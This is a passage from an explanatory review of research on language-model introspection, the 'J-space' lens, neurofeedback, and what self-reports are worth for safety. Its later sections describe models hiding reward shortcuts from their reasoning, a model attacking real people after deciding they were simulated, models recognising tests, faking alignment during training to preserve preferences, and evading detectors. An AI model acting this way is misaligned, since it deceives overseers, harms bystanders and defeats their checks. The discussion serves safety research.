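The J-space also contains steps that a model never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the number, rather than the vector for "ant" already containing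 some "6".

The rest of the activation also contains information about the spider, so the J-space might not be special. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues constructed representations of concepts without using the lens, split them into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated both experiments with each part:

| Part that the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest reports | Answer matched the new intermediate step |
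|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space did better than the part outside it, although it contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the first experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. Much of the outside part's effect came from changing the J-space in later layers. When the researchers blocked those changes, the outside part's success rate in the second experiment fell from 28 to 6 per cent.

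Models can change the contents of the J-space when asked. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "orange" in many layers, along with "thinking" and "imagery". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling the model to ignore a concept left more of it in the J-space than giving no instruction, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. But merely mentioning a concept sometimes had almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it, so some of this apparent control may just be the effect of reading about the concept in the prompt.

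### What happens outside the J-space

Claude keeps track of the number of characters in a line so that it can break text at the right width, but this count enters the J-space only when the model is asked about it. While Claude breaks lines, the lens shows no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

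Similarly, after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 was working on a Spanish passage, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Dehaene and colleagues suspect that a similar gap explains Claude's false account of how it adds 36 and 59, though they consider this insufficiently documented. Features such as the one for sums near 92 might contribute to the answer without entering the J-space.

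To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was about to write. With the strongest form of this removal, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model remained almost as good at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive, and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

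Removing these vectors also made models describe their own experience in a detached, mechanical way, though they still wrote fluently. Their descriptions of what another person felt on opening a letter from a long-lost friend changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support rich descriptions of experience in general, so the effect is poor evidence that the models had been observing themselves.

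### Signs of self-monitoring

A model's representations of spiders, countries and line lengths are first-order content, even when the model uses them flexibly. However, a few of the lens readouts seem to be about the model itself.

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to play characters such as a cynic, a demon or a poet. At the marker where the model's turn begins, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer". These words didn't rank highly when the researchers told the model to be Claude, and never did in the pretrained version of the model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. The word "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations, so the model was not echoing the text. However, an attentive reader would also describe such a conversation as fictional, so the representation could be about the text and not about the network's processing.

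In another experiment, the model had to continue an answer that already chose an option it had earlier rejected, such as low food prices over animal welfare. Immediately after that choice, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than after a factual error or a choice that was out of character for somebody else. Yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. If "BUT" does represent an objection, the model seems to have made little use of it.

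In the most suggestive result, the model was told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93 per cent, compared with 30 and 17 per cent in the pretrained version. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model copied the sentence perfectly every time, so the text gave no sign that it had failed to suppress the concept.

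A representation of "I am thinking about the bridge and I shouldn't be" would clearly be second-order. But the model almost never succeeded in suppressing the concept with these prompts, so the words might be a response to the instruction alone, since anyone who reads "don't think about the bridge" can guess that the attempt will fail. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. Researchers could test this by comparing trials with the same instruction in which suppression succeeded, or by removing the bridge from the activations to see whether "damn" disappears. They could also remove "damn" and see whether the model becomes worse at suppressing the thought.

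Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains second-order representations or just first-order content in a more accessible form. In some recent theories, a second-order representation works like a pointer that marks how reliable a first-order one is. The J-space instead mostly repeats content in a verbal format, though labels such as "fake" or "imagined" might affect how the network treats related content elsewhere. Explicit descriptions of the model's own mental activity, such as "thinking", are rare in the lens. They sometimes appear in earlier layers than the content they accompany, as if the network represented the task of imagining fruit before it represented an orange, but the prompt had asked the model to imagine fruit.

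### Training a model to reflect

If models reason with representations of what they could say, training them to say different things about a situation should change how they act in it, even when nobody asks them about it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers had Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each, and added a question such as what the most honest thing to do would be. The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to write these reflections without them. They trained it only on the reflections, not on its actions in the tasks.

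The tests contained no reflection questions. In one, the model had to report an agent's progress as its own after the agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, the instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

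After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model wrote anything. Removing the vectors for these words returned the first score to 0.22, almost the original level, and did not change the untrained model's score. In the test with professional roles, removing the same vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.23, so other changes must explain part of the improvement on that test.

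This is good evidence that what a model is ready to say can affect what it does. But the reflections were mostly about principles and the situation, so the training did not give the model a description of its own processing. Researchers have also trained models to explain their own procedures, and a similar experiment with those explanations would be more informative. If learning to describe its arithmetic errors made a model check its sums more carefully, even when no one asked for the description, the model would be using something close to a self-model.

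### Comparison with the brain

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Above all, Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, which any explanation of how a model directs its own reasoning would have to include.

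Dehaene and colleagues, whose work on global workspace theory inspired the study, call it a landmark but see the transformer's lack of recurrence as a key difference from the brain. Gurnee and colleagues point out that successive layers can substitute for recurrence, but only for as many steps as there are layers.

Several of the tests that Dehaene and colleagues proposed come from research on human consciousness:

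- **Sudden entry.** To look for the abrupt switch seen in human brains, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions smoothly, but from about a third of the way through, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other.
- **Competition for space.** About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them concern the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point. Holding a concept in mind also made it somewhat worse at mental arithmetic.
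- **Bridging a gap.** The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired its predictions when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.
- **Resisting a habit.** A passage about croissants and the Louvre suggests France, and the model has to name either France or some other country. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often.

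The last result is a clear case of control, because the model needs a representation of the tempting answer to reject it. But a representation of "France" and an instruction to avoid the implied country could be enough, so the result doesn't require a second-order representation. Dehaene and colleagues also ask whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors, and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. Of their proposals, this would test self-monitoring most directly.

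### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people see a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For example, a patient might try to lower a score that reflects the brain's response to pictures of spiders. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to language models. They averaged a model's activations over a sentence to get a vector $\bar h$, chose a direction $w$, and calculated

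$$s=w\cdot\bar h$$

Each sentence got the label 1 if its $s$ was high and 0 if it was low. After seeing labeled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence or write a sentence that would get a particular label.

Llama 3.1 8B learned to do both. It did best when $w$ was the direction that separated descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. It did less well with principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and worst with the low-ranked ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their activations, and called this part a metacognitive space.

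Singh and colleagues object that a model could predict the label just by judging the sentence. For example, "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" obviously describes bad behaviour. To remove this clue, they shuffled the moral labels before calculating $w$. The new direction still measured something in the activations, but it no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

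For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They found the same problem in Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where models predicted how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. If the prompt claimed that the capital of France was Rome, a classifier given only "France" and "Rome" could do the task. On one set of labels, the classifier was right 57 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent.

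Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also injected a representation of the false belief, which changed the model's predictions although the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues answer that the injection may only have disturbed a calculation based on the two names. Their own test with shuffled labels also has a weakness, because a model might have access to meaningful directions in its activations but not to arbitrary ones, just as people can report fear but not the activity of a random group of neurons. But the original experiments can't distinguish such access from reading the text well, so they don't establish privileged access.

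Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which a model couldn't improve its results by rereading its own output. The model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score without knowing what it measured. The score was calculated from the model's activations and rewarded, for instance, either positive or negative sentiment. Of 120 comparisons across four models, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. More than half of the 45 came from the sentiment data, where a high score may act like praise. That could make the activations more positive without any attempt to control them.

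*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found somewhat clearer evidence. It used 42 measures of activations, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text. When Gemma 4 31B could write its own sentences, it moved its scores by 24 points on a scale where most ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had probably learned which sentences move the scores.

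With a fixed sentence, Baldelli and colleagues told ten models either to raise or to lower the score, and ran matching sessions with random scores. They measured control by

$$D=\left(y_{\text{raise}}-y^{\text{random}}_{\text{raise}}\right)-\left(y_{\text{lower}}-y^{\text{random}}_{\text{lower}}\right)$$

where each $y$ is the average value of the measure. Any effect of real scores that doesn't depend on the instruction cancels out. After 30 turns, $D$ had reached only 0.4 points in Gemma 4 31B, but 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.5 27B. In the other seven models, it was never more than 0.2 points from zero.

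Three models therefore have a little control over how they process a fixed sentence. They may not have monitored their own states, because they could use the score to tell how they were doing. A model with a working self-model would have to get that information from its own internal state.

Claude's success with citrus fruits looks much more impressive, but that instruction named the concept. Gurnee and colleagues report that such instructions change only the J-space part of a representation. Baldelli and colleagues' measures may have been hard to control because they lay mostly outside the J-space. If so, a model should do better when the score measures a direction in its J-space, even if nobody tells it which word the direction stands for.

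## What would follow for the safety of AI systems?

A company about to let an AI agent pay its invoices would want to know whether the agent has any aim besides paying them correctly. It can test the agent on sample invoices, but an agent that diverts only very large payments could pass every test. If the agent had accurate self-knowledge, the company could ask the agent about its goals, how sure it is of its judgements, and why it approved a particular payment. Lindsey suggests that well-grounded answers to such questions could make models' behaviour more transparent to users.

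An agent's answers about its uncertainty are the easiest to check, because researchers can compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. They can also compare its stated reasons with its internal computation, though so far only in simple cases such as addition. Answers about its goals are the hardest to check, because a goal may not affect behaviour until the agent has an opportunity to act on it.

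### Training a model to report on itself

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed a way to make such answers more trustworthy. They were mainly interested in moral status, which a being has if it deserves consideration for its own sake, as most people think a dog does. Whether an AI system has it may depend on whether the system has conscious experiences, pain or desires. Scientists study these states in people largely by asking about them. But a language model that writes "I am in pain" may only be imitating the people who wrote its training text. Later training can also bias the answer either way. Users of romantic chatbots may prefer ones that claim to have feelings, while a company that thinks AI can't be conscious may train its models to deny being conscious.

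Perez and Long would start by asking a model questions whose answers researchers can check, such as how well it will do on a certain topic, or whether it looks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car. Researchers would train the model on some types of question and test it on others. A model that learned to apply the terms "uncertainty" and "internal representation" correctly to itself might then do the same with "pain" and "desire".

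To limit the influence of general knowledge, developers would filter out or label text that could bias the answers, and would avoid rewarding or penalising claims about consciousness. They would also train a control model on similar questions that don't require introspection. Suppose the control model claims to have desires 10 per cent of the time and the introspectively trained model 30 per cent. The odds of such a claim have then risen by a factor of

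$$\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9}\approx 3.9$$

This measures how much the training changed the answers, but not whether it made them more accurate, so Perez and Long add further checks. The answers should stay the same when researchers reword the question or retrain the model with different random numbers. They should also withstand argument. Someone who stubs a toe still believes that it hurts after hearing an argument that pain doesn't exist, so a belief based on introspection should be harder to shake than one based on reading. This last check seems weak by itself, because a model that had learned to repeat a denial whatever the argument would also pass it.

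Failing the checks wouldn't show that a model lacks the state in question. A parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" probably can feel pain, but its words are poor evidence of that. The training could also create the state it was meant to reveal, since some theories hold that consciousness consists in representing one's own states. Perez and Long point out that a "no" would still be informative in that case, because if the training can only add consciousness, a model that lacks it afterwards also lacked it before.

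Binder, Plunkett, Li and their colleagues have since carried out parts of this plan, using questions about a model's answers, decision weights and activations. Training made the models' reports more accurate, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge, and questions about pain and desire are even further from the training questions. Shiller also found that current models habitually deny having mental states, which is the kind of bias that Perez and Long wanted developers to avoid.

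### What is a report worth?

Suppose that 1 in 100 agents like the company's has a hidden aim, and that agents detect such aims as well as Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts. At best, the model reported about 20 per cent of the injected concepts, with no false alarms in 100 trials. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 per cent, since at that rate the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 per cent.

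Now imagine asking 10,000 agents whether they have a hidden aim. Of the 100 that have one, 20 say yes. Of the other 9,900, up to 297 say yes by mistake. The probability that an agent that says yes really has a hidden aim is therefore at least

$$P(\text{aim}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{20}{20+297}\approx 6\%$$

The other 80 agents with a hidden aim say no, as do at least 9,603 of those without one. An agent that says no therefore still has about a 0.8 per cent chance of having a hidden aim, compared with 1 per cent before anybody asked.

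An agent's "no" when asked whether it has a hidden aim is weak evidence that it has none, because agents with a hidden aim say "no" 80 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for agents without one. For a "no" to reduce the probability of a hidden aim from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the agent would have to detect about 90 per cent of hidden aims. Ten "no" answers would have about the same effect if they were independent, since $0.8^{10}$ is about 0.11. But an agent that misses an aim once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

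The probability that a "yes" is correct could be far higher than 6 per cent. If the false alarm rate were only 0.1 per cent, about 10 of the 9,900 agents would say yes by mistake, and the probability would be 67 per cent. Confirming such a low rate would take about 3,000 control trials without a false alarm. Running more control trials may therefore be the easiest way to make self-reports more useful, even if detection doesn't improve.

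The true rate at which an agent detects a hidden aim could be much lower than 20 per cent, because the aim would be part of its weights and might cause no sudden change for it to notice.

### Knowing and telling

An agent can report a hidden aim only if it knows about the aim and is willing to say so. If $k$ is the chance that it knows and $t$ is the chance that it tells when it does know, then

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{aim})=k\,t$$

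In concept injection, the model has no obvious reason to hide the injected concept. If an agent with a hidden aim knew about it 20 per cent of the time but admitted it in only a quarter of those cases, the detection rate would fall to 5 per cent, and a denial would be almost no evidence that the aim was absent. Dishonesty can also raise the false alarm rate. For example, Perez and Long imagine a model without feelings that claims it will be sad unless the user helps it with a task.

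Better introspection increases $k$ but needn't increase $t$. It could even reduce $t$, because an agent has to know about an aim to plan how to hide it. Lindsey also warns that introspective awareness might make more advanced deception possible.

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving that behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

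According to Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. If these signs are a fair measure, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

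Anyone who judged this model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. The same could happen with self-reports. If developers penalise a model for admitting to a bad aim, it may admit to bad aims less often without having fewer of them. The model may only have learned to avoid certain words, which doesn't require a plan to deceive.

A sincere answer can also fail to predict behaviour. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. While carrying out the task, it often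 used invalid arguments to conclude that the people were simulated. A company that had only interviewed the model would have mispredicted its behaviour, even though the model's answer about the harm was correct.

### Recognising a test

Mythos 5 was wrong to think that its targets were simulated, but models are often right to suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

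Recognising a test requires little self-knowledge. Tests often contain clues, such as a made-up company or a temptation that seems too convenient, and an attentive reader could spot these without knowing anything about the model's activations. The model does have to apply to itself the fact that developers test AI systems, which is a simple form of self-representation, but that fact is in its training text. The 96 per cent figure also includes every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whatever it concluded.

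A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety, even if it doesn't involve a detailed self-model, because it can change what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the readings connected the model's awareness of a test with a particular choice it made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size of the effect on behaviour, or even its direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

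The detection and false alarm rates that researchers measure for self-reports may not hold outside tests, because a model that recognises a test may answer differently elsewhere. A more detailed self-model could make this worse, since a system that knew how it behaves when it isn't being tested could imitate or conceal that behaviour on purpose.

### Anticipating training and redesigning oneself

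Suppose a model prefers blunt answers and predicts that training will penalise them until the preference disappears. It could answer politely during training to preserve the preference. To do this, the model only needs to know that penalising a behaviour makes it rarer, which it can learn from any textbook on machine learning. It doesn't need to predict exactly how training would change its weights, which is far beyond anything models have shown in experiments on self-knowledge. A detailed self-model would help it judge which of its preferences were at risk, but the danger doesn't depend on having one.

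Perez and Long acknowledged that introspective training might increase such risks, though nobody had shown that it did. They recommended keeping models with this training away from tools they don't need, such as the ability to run code, and protecting their weights from theft. They also suggested that researchers could ask a model how it recognises a car, but should not train it to identify which dangerous behaviours its training fails to discourage.

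A system that could edit its own weights might use self-knowledge to become more capable while keeping its goals. It would have to know which parts of the network produce those goals and what else those parts do. No experiment has come close to this. The model that repaired a damaged copy of itself found the damage by looking for abnormally large numbers, and there is no reason to expect goals to stand out like that. If the system also tried to prove formally that its successor would reason correctly, it would face the Löbian obstacle.

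A system that doesn't know which parts of its network produce its goals might still modify itself, and could then change those goals by accident. Developers have a similar problem when they try to improve a model without disturbing its good values. The same knowledge would help them, so the consequences for safety depend heavily on whether they have it too.

### Reading the network from outside

Developers can look for hidden aims in a model's activations without relying on the model to report them, which is the main reason to consider this approach more dependable than self-reports. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour can't reliably deal with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. Their argument also applies to self-reports, since these are a kind of behaviour.

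Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods for studying a network's internals are good enough for the most serious failures. The Jacobian lens misses many concepts, and natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off a detector, it might learn to evade the detector while keeping the aim the detector was built to find, much as Google's model learned to take shortcuts silently.

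Perez and Long recommend using both kinds of evidence, because each can support the other. Suppose a detector finds half of all hidden aims and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If its errors are independent of the agent's, and the agent's false alarm rate is 3 per cent, the original probability of 1 per cent changes as follows:

| Agent's answer | Detector | Probability of a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
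| Yes | Not used | 6% |
| Not asked | Alarm | 9% |
| Yes | Alarm | 40% |
| No | Alarm | 8% |
| No | No alarm | 0.4% |

Agreement between the detector and the agent's own answer is much stronger evidence than either alone, while a denial from the agent does little to weaken the evidence from an alarm. But their errors may not be independent. If the agent has just read a story about a scheming robot, the story could cause both a false alarm and a false admission.

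Perez and Long expected that examining a model's internals would at first mostly discredit its self-reports, for example by showing that its claims about its feelings came from science fiction. However, asking an agent an open question about its aims might reveal one that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a detector for diverted payments will find only diverted payments.
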